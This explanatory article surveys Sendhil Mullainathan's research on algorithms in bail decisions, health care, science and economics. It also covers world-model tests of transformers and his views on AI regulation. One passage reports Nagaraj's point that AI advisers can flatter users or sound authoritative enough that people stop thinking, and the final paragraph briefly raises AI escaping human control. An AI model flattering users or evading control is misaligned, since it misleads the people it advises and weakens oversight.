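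The city's Criminal Justice Agency, a nonprofit, has long given judges a recommendation on whether to release each defendant. It began using a new formula in November 2019 (Peterson, *CJA's Updated Release Assessment*, 2020). Luminosity, a research firm, and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York led the work and wrote the technical account, *Updating the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Release Assessment* (2020). Ludwig runs the Crime Lab, ideas42 designed the report that judges receive, and Kleinberg was one of seven outside advisers. Mullainathan was not among the advisers, so his influence came mainly through his co-authors and ideas42, which he had helped to found.

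The tool is a scorecard with eight factors, including recent warrants for missing court, past convictions, pending cases, and whether the defendant has a phone. Each defendant starts with 25 points and loses six for a warrant within the past year and three for having no phone. The designers used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, so that lawyers could check a score and correct it in court. This probably made the tool less accurate, since the bail study had found that machine learning produced gains 25 percent larger than logistic regression did.

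The designers chose one of the options from the simulation, setting the cutoffs to recommend release for as many people as possible without increasing the expected number of missed court dates. Ludwig and colleagues report that, on the same data, the old formula recommended release for 32 percent of Black defendants and 41 percent of white defendants, while the new one recommended it for about 84 percent of both groups.

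Judges have often departed from the tool's recommendations. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) examined 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release without conditions in 88 percent of them. Where it did, judges agreed in 83 percent of misdemeanor cases, 51 percent of nonviolent felony cases and 30 percent of violent felony cases. In the violent felony cases where the tool recommended release without conditions, judges granted it to 43 percent of white defendants and 26 percent of Black defendants. Adjusting for charges, criminal history and other factors reduced this gap from 17 percentage points to 9.

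Part of the reason is that judges put extra weight on criminal records and unstable housing, which the score already includes. But Goh and colleagues could not tell whether judges had considered the recommendation at all. Judges may have agreed with it on misdemeanors by coincidence, especially since a 2019 state law ended cash bail for most misdemeanors from January 2020. The tool's effect is therefore uncertain. Ludwig and colleagues estimated that it prevents about 1,000 jail stays a year and saves the city far more than the roughly $4 million it cost to build, but their estimate relied on an assumption about how closely judges would follow it. A formal evaluation was still unfinished in early 2024.

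Results from other places are mixed. Ludwig and colleagues describe research in Kentucky, where judges followed a new tool's recommendations at first, then drifted back toward their old habits, and in Virginia, where a tool had no detectable effect on jailing or crime. Individual judges also differ greatly. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* found that 15 percent of judges followed release recommendations less than 40 percent of the time, while 22 percent followed them more than 70 percent of the time.

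In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested whether judges made better bail decisions than an algorithm when they overrode it. They found that 90 percent of judges did worse. The other 10 percent did better, apparently because they made good use of information the algorithm lacked. This supports the bail study's conclusion about most judges, but it also means that requiring every judge to follow the algorithm would prevent some good decisions.

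### The hospital algorithm

In medicine, Mullainathan worked mainly with Obermeyer. In one study, they examined how emergency-room doctors decide which patients with chest pain to test for a heart attack. An algorithm predicted risk much better than the doctors, which suggested that doctors were testing many low-risk patients and missing some high-risk ones. Ludwig and colleagues calculated from those results that better targeting and a stricter standard for testing could cut tests of Medicare patients by about a third with no overall loss to society.

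Obermeyer and Mullainathan's most influential medical paper, written with Brian Powers and Christine Vogeli, was *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, published in *Science* in 2019. It found racial bias in a commercial program that affected the care of millions of Americans. Hospitals used the program's scores to find the sickest patients and offer them extra help, such as additional nursing care and appointments. The program did not use race, but among patients whose scores were just high enough to qualify automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

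The disparity arose because the program used the predicted cost of a patient's future care as a stand-in for medical need. Sicker people usually cost more, but hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. Because the program predicted cost accurately for both groups, it underestimated how sick Black patients were. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a mixture of health and cost instead, which reduced their measure of bias by 84 percent.

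Mullainathan took a fairly hopeful lesson from this. In a *New York Times* column that year, he compared the study with his résumé experiment and argued that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. A company can retrain a program on a better target, but there is no similar way to retrain thousands of employers. *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020), which he co-wrote, makes the broader point that developers often choose a target for convenience, and that the choice can matter a great deal.

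The same paper contains a serious objection to the hopeful version. Cost may have been exactly what hospitals and insurers wanted to predict, since they pay the bills. In that case the program was working as intended, and the conflict was between the companies' interests and the public's. Fixing such a problem would take regulation, because pointing out the error would not be enough. Rambachan and colleagues suggest that regulators should be able to inspect a company's training data and methods.

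A better target can also be hard to find, because no single number captures health. Counting chronic illnesses is an improvement on cost, but a patient who rarely sees a doctor will have fewer diagnoses on record, so some of the original bias may remain. Changing the target also doesn't fix unequal predictions that have other causes. An algorithm may be less accurate for one group, or the groups may really differ in the outcome because of poverty or past discrimination.

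When groups differ in this way, some unfairness is unavoidable. In 2016 Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that a risk score cannot generally meet three reasonable standards at once: a given score means the same actual risk in each group, people who go on to have the outcome get the same average score in each group, and so do people who do not have it. A score can meet all three only when prediction is perfect or the outcome is equally common in both groups. New York's designers prioritized the first standard, and Black, Hispanic and white defendants with the same score appear in court at similar rates.

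### Judges and mugshots

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), Ludwig and Mullainathan trained an algorithm on data from North Carolina to predict whether a judge would jail a defendant, using only the defendant's mugshot. The photograph alone accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions.

The algorithm did not show which facial features mattered, so they used a second program that generates realistic faces. It altered a face gradually to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail. They then showed people pairs of these faces and asked what had changed. Their answers included grooming and how wide or full the face looked. When other people rated real mugshots for these features, the ratings helped predict judges' decisions. Defendants who looked well groomed or had wider, rounder faces were more likely to go free, and differences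 in race or other demographics did not explain this.

Mullainathan told Simison that this was "a connection that no one noticed", including public defenders and the judges themselves. It is still a hypothesis about why judges decide as they do. Someone who looks neat in a booking photo may also be sober, or have a home to return to, and a judge could be responding to that instead. To separate these explanations, researchers would need an experiment similar to the résumé one that varied a defendant's appearance at random and kept the rest of the case the same.

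## The return to MIT and his case for AI that extends human abilities

Mullainathan describes his work since returning to MIT in 2024 as a third phase, in which he wants to build algorithms that directly benefit people. Behavioral economists had learned a lot about human mistakes, he told MIT Better World, but their remedies were "often too wooden" for the problems people face. According to MIT News, he expects the next breakthroughs to come from understanding people and algorithms together, and he thought MIT was among the best at both.

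At MIT he leads a research center called the Bike Shop. The name goes back to a chart in the March 1973 issue of *Scientific American* that compared how efficiently different animals move. A person on a bicycle was far more efficient than the rest. Mullainathan wants computers to be "bicycles for the mind", a phrase Steve Jobs made famous.

One of his current projects is about the mistakes pupils in India make in mathematics. A teacher can easily see that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 is wrong, but it is harder to tell from a whole class's homework which pupils believe that you add the tops and bottoms of fractions and which ones just slipped. Mullainathan, Rambachan and researchers in India plan to use AI to find where pupils go wrong in thousands of examples of homework. They call the result a "cartography of confusion", which teachers could use to decide what to explain again. They were still collecting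 the examples when Simison described the project in December 2025.

### Automation as a choice

Mullainathan distinguishes automation, which means building AI to do what people already do, from augmentation, which means building it to help people do what they find hard. He thinks developers have chosen automation and could choose differently. According to the La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Hilldale lecturer Sendhil Mullainathan*, he argued in his lecture "We're Building the Wrong AI" that automation would add little to growth and might eliminate jobs, while augmentation could greatly increase growth and make people more productive.

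Mullainathan blames benchmarks, the standard tests on which AI researchers compete, for encouraging AI that replaces people. He made this argument at a panel discussion led by the economist David Autor, according to getAbstract's summary. Well-known benchmarks asked programs to recognize handwritten digits or label photographs, which people could already do, so a researcher who wanted the top score had to build a substitute for a person. Mullainathan wants equally competitive benchmarks that reward people and machines for working well together.

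Such a benchmark might compare doctors' diagnoses with and without a program's help. That would be slow and expensive, because each new program would need a new trial with doctors, whereas a computer can grade a photo-labeling test in minutes. This may be one reason developers prefer the older kind of benchmark. Recent tests of office work often grade the program alone too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI graded six recent models on tasks from its own work, against the standard it expects of its employees. None met the standard on any task, but even meeting it would have shown only that a model could replace an employee, not that it could help one work better.

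One piece of evidence for augmentation comes from customer support. In an April 2025 interview with Justin Lahart of *The Wall Street Journal*, Mullainathan cited support workers who kept their gains when the AI was switched off. *Generative AI at Work*, the study behind this example, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, followed about 5,000 workers. With a program suggesting replies during customer chats, workers resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour on average. The program was off only during unplanned outages, when workers were still faster than before they had it. Those who had followed its suggestions closely kept more of the gain.

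So the example holds up, and it suggests that people learned from the program. It also shows how easily one kind of AI can become the other, since a company whose software suggests good replies may soon let the software send them. Mullainathan's own favorite example of a useful machine, the spreadsheet, automates a human skill, but by his account it also made something new possible. In an interview reissued as Chicago Booth Review's *Can AI Even Be Regulated?* (2025), he said that Excel does work that once needed armies of scribes, and that without it a corporation the size of General Electric couldn't keep its accounts.

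His clearer examples are tasks that nobody does well now. He told Simison about an algorithm that compared the electrocardiograms of people who later died of sudden cardiac arrest with similar-looking ones from people who did not. It found tiny differences that doctors had missed, which might help identify patients who need a pacemaker. He has also suggested showing judges and doctors what they would normally decide in a similar case. "Average-you is better than you," he told MIT News, because the average leaves out the effects of a bad mood or a slow drive to work that day. The idea follows from the bail study, in which a prediction of judges' decisions did better than the decisions themselves. A judge could still have a good reason to depart from the average, but would have to think about what it was.

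### Behavioral Economics 2.0

Mullainathan has tried to turn this into a program for economics. In his lecture to the American Economic Association in January 2025, he argued that economics is about decisions, and that algorithms change how economists study, model and improve them. In the abstract of Mullainathan (2025), *Economics in the Age of Algorithms*, he claims that algorithms offer new research methods and allow new kinds of intervention, and that economists will have to change their basic theories to account for them.

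Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) develop the claim about interventions in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*. They start with a nudge in which a company enrolls workers in a retirement plan by default. Saving goes up, and behavioral economists have usually counted this as a success. But whether a worker is better off depends on where the money comes from. The worker may spend less on things that don't matter much, or may borrow on a credit card or stop visiting aging parents.

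To make the problem precise, they write D(X) for the decision a person makes in circumstances X, and D\*(X) for the one that person would make after careful thought about all the information available at the time. They call the second decision the person's reflective equilibrium, borrowing the term from the philosopher John Rawls. The error is the difference:

ε(X) = D(X) − D\*(X).

Each familiar approach makes an assumption about this error. Those who would leave people alone assume it is zero or close to it. Those who nudge assume that everyone errs in the same direction, for example by saving too little, or that most people do and the harm to the rest is acceptable. Designers of recommender systems, such as the ones that suggest films, assume that errors are random and average out among people with similar traits. They can then predict what someone would choose and offer that.

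An invented example shows how each can fail. Three workers each save 3 percent of their pay, and all three accept their employer's new default of 6 percent.

| Worker | Saves now | Would save on reflection | Error now | Error under the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, no other savings | 3% | 8% | −5 | −2 |
| Ben, high-interest card debt | 3% | 0% | +3 | +6 |
| Carla, saves through her husband's plan | 3% | 3% | 0 | +3 |

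The nudge moves Ana closer to what she would want to save, but it moves Ben and Carla further away. The average size of the error grows from 2.7 points to 3.7, even though total saving doubles and the nudge looks like a success. Leaving people alone would have kept Ana five points short. Because people like Ana save 3 percent, a recommender system would suggest 3 percent.

Mullainathan had already criticized recommender systems on these grounds. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023) imagine a "smart" pantry that restocks itself based on what people eat. Someone who eats chips late at night and regrets it would find the pantry full of chips. The better such a system predicts behavior, the more faithfully it may reproduce the mistake. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and Naushan (2023) likewise argue that designers need psychology to distinguish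 what users prefer from what they do.

The model for the alternative is Save More Tomorrow, a savings plan that Thaler and the economist Shlomo Benartzi tested before this technology existed. A consultant talked with employees about their finances and then let them commit part of their future raises to retirement. The company offered the advice to 315 employees, and 286 wanted it. Of those 286, 28 percent raised their saving at once, 56 percent chose to start with their next raise, and 16 percent did not increase it. Ludwig and colleagues think an algorithm could give such advice to everyone, and could also forecast things that human advisers predict badly, such as the risk of losing a job.

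They also suggest that AI could translate confusing terms and warn people about common errors in reasoning. They had a language model rewrite two credit card offers to make the late fees easy to see. If regulators require a company to disclose a fee, the company can hide it in a new way, but a program that reads the whole document could still find it. This is plausible, but they did not test whether people who read the rewritten offers chose better cards.

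There is better evidence that practice can improve decisions. In a randomized trial with 2,070 Chicago police officers, a training program reduced both non-lethal uses of force and discretionary arrests for minor offenses by 23 percent. Part of the training was a computerized simulator that put officers in ambiguous situations and gave them feedback on their errors. The trial can't show how much of the effect came from the simulator.

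The hardest question is how to tell whether an algorithm has brought a person closer to reflective equilibrium. Ludwig and colleagues propose testing whether the decision is stable. Suppose an app has helped 10,000 people choose a savings rate. Its designers could pick a few hundred at random and show them new information, a different framing or a rival suggestion. If most people keep their choice, it was probably close to their considered judgment. Ludwig and colleagues call the test imperfect, and it is, since it would also be passed by stubborn people and by anyone the app had misled with confident advice.

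Abhishek Nagaraj, of the University of California, Berkeley, likes the general idea but thinks the test looks at too short a period. In *A comment on "Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium"* (Nagaraj, 2025), he imagines a seventy-year-old who realizes that a choice which once passed the test has turned out badly. Ludwig and colleagues exclude such regret by definition, because they judge a decision only by what the person could have known at the time. That seems fair to the decision-maker, but it leaves open whether the earlier or the later judgment should count when they conflict.

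Nagaraj also points out that AI advisers can flatter people by agreeing with whatever they say they want, or sound so authoritative that people stop thinking. People also tend to value a decision more when they feel it is their own. To test the idea, he ran a small simulation in which AI agents chose between a practical car and a luxury one. When he biased an agent toward luxury, a general reminder about practicality didn't change its choice, but a prompt to reflect on its own values did. This is very weak evidence, as Nagaraj more or less says. The agents were programs, and the prompt appeared only after an agent had chosen the luxury car, so it was designed to correct that error.

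### Patchwork sciences and the search for anomalies

Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Science in the Age of Algorithms*, extend the argument to research. They argue that most sciences use competing theories side by side, whereas textbooks describe one theory lasting until a better one replaces it. Economists, for example, have two main theories of how people value the future. In the older one, each further month of delay makes a reward less attractive by the same proportion. In the newer one, people are especially impatient about any delay that starts now, which explains why they keep putting off their diets. The newer theory has a lot of evidence for it, but economists still use both and pick one for each problem, largely by intuition.

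They call fields like this patchwork sciences, and count medicine, biology, psychology and even chemistry among them. The equations of quantum mechanics govern every chemical reaction, but chemists predict reactions with a collection of partial rules about how bonds break and form. In closed sciences, above all mathematics, the rules are fixed and the difficulty is searching through their consequences.

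They also give a formal reason why a patchwork can last. Let an outcome be y = g\*(x, z), where x is what researchers measure and z is everything else that matters. A theory allows only a limited set of formulas linking x to y, while a machine-learning program can fit almost any pattern, so the program often predicts better when data is plentiful. But z differs between settings, so a pattern that held in one may not hold in another. A simple theory needs little data to fit and carries over to new settings more easily. It can even predict better than a truer theory when much of what matters is unmeasured.

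The distinction between closed and patchwork sciences fits what has happened since. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a central problem of analysis since 1991, and a computer could check the proof. In Epoch AI's tests of everyday research the following month, models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on first attempts and have trouble picking out the key findings. Picking out key findings takes judgment, which matters most in a patchwork science because it has no fixed rules.

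Mullainathan and Rambachan think algorithms can take over part of it. Their best example is the search for anomalies, small cases that a theory cannot explain. The most famous one in economics came from Maurice Allais in 1953. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with an 89 percent chance of $1 million removed from both options. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, removing the same thing from both options can't change which option is better.

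Allais found this by thinking hard about the theory. Mullainathan and Rambachan's procedure trains a machine-learning model on people's choices, then searches for the smallest sets of choices where the model's predictions differ sharply from the theory's. It rediscovered the Allais paradox and produced anomalies new to the literature. When people faced these choices for real money, they violated the theory about as often as in the classic cases.

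That result and the mugshot study support their claim that software can help generate ideas as well as test them. Expected utility theory was a convenient test case, however, because it is mathematically exact and economists already knew that it fails. Many theories in psychology or medicine are too imprecise for a program to contradict, and someone still has to explain any anomaly that a program finds.

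More ambitiously, the two economists imagine programs that learn which theory works best in which setting, and even theories stored inside neural networks instead of equations. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *Abduction, Judgment, and Algorithms*, ask whether this would still be a bicycle for the mind or something closer to a "self-driving bicycle". If the full theory exists only inside the AI, scientists may understand just fragments of it, and the software may replace them. The objection is a good one because it uses Mullainathan's own standard. He and Rambachan leave some work for people, such as deciding what to measure, but much of the understanding would no longer be human.

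Agrawal and colleagues also doubted that AI was ready. They cited its poor results on the ARC puzzles, in which a solver has to infer a rule from a few colored grids. That evidence is out of date. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent on the second version of the test, according to ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The other evidence Agrawal and colleagues cited came from Mullainathan's own research.

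### Testing whether a model has learned how the world works

A program can predict well without capturing the structure that makes its predictions right. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), the computer scientist Keyon Vafa, Mullainathan and three colleagues trained models on directions from New York taxi rides. The models nearly always gave legal turns and usually reached the destination. But the street map implied by their answers included many roads that do not exist, and they did much worse when the researchers forced them to take detours. In the researchers' terms, the models lacked a correct world model, an internal representation of the rules or structure behind the data, which here meant the city's streets.

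In the next study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions were accurate even for solar systems that were not in its training data. The researchers compare this to Johannes Kepler, who could predict planets' movements from the shapes of their orbits. They wanted to know whether the model had also learned Newton's explanation for those shapes, the force of gravity.

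To find out, they trained the model further on a small number of examples showing the force on a planet. If it had already represented the orbits in Newton's terms, a few examples should have been enough, but its predictions of the force were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched those predictions, they got a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each set of solar systems. The model seemed to have learned separate rules of thumb.

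They tested models of the board game Othello in a similar way. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. The researchers gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, trained a model on a few of them, and looked at its guesses for the rest. A model that understands the game should give the same answer for two sequences that end in the same position, and should often give different answers for different positions. The second check is needed because a model that always answered 0 would pass the first. The models tended to treat positions as the same when they allowed the same next moves, even if the pieces were arranged differently, which is a sensible shortcut for a program trained only to predict legal moves.

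Mullainathan and Rambachan concluded in October 2025 that "today's foundation models are pattern matchers, not world modelers". These experiments don't support so broad a conclusion. The taxi and orbit models had learned from narrow data, and the orbit data gave planetary positions but not forces. A general-purpose model has also been trained on physics textbooks and can write out Newton's law on request. It might still fail to apply the law consistently, but the orbit transformer's results can't show whether that is true of the far more capable models of 2026. The lasting contribution is the method, which Vafa and colleagues designed to work on any model that can learn from new examples. They also found that models with better scores did better on new tasks that depended on the underlying rules.

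### Who controls AI

Mullainathan gave his views on control and regulation in "Who Controls AI?", an episode of the podcast *Capitalisn't* recorded soon after OpenAI's board briefly fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. One of the hosts, the economist Luigi Zingales, thought that a few companies dominated the AI industry, but Mullainathan called it "a free-for-all". He argued that training costs were falling, open-source models were improving, and the leading companies had an interest in seeming further ahead than they were. He therefore thought that regulating OpenAI would not stop a laboratory in China or Iran.

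When the show reissued the interview in February 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had just claimed to match OpenAI's performance at a fraction of the cost, and Zingales said Mullainathan had been right. His co-host, the journalist Bethany McLean, was less sure. She thought DeepSeek might have shown only that following a leader is cheap, in which case a few rich companies could still decide how the technology develops.

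His main proposal was to hold whoever uses an algorithm responsible for what it does. If a hospital's chatbot gave dangerous advice, the hospital would be as liable as if a nurse had given it. Lawmakers could then grant exemptions where the benefits justified them, such as for software that reads X-rays for people with no access to a doctor. Liability would give hospitals a strong reason to check the algorithms they buy. As McLean pointed out, the approach works less well for harms with no obvious defendant, such as the loss of many of a town's jobs.

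He also worried about governments using AI to censor writing or to find people to arrest. He thought developers were understating the difficulty of alignment, the effort to make AI act on the right values, and settling for "Band-Aids". People disagree about what the right values are, so putting a nonprofit board in charge only moves the decision to a different small group. He liked the idea of letting randomly chosen citizens vote on specific design questions, and suggested trying it first in an older industry such as utilities.

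Mullainathan was sure that AI would eventually make everyone better off, and he saw regulation as a way to achieve this. The interview did not cover the danger that AI systems might escape human control, which Zingales raised after it ended, in the reissued episode.
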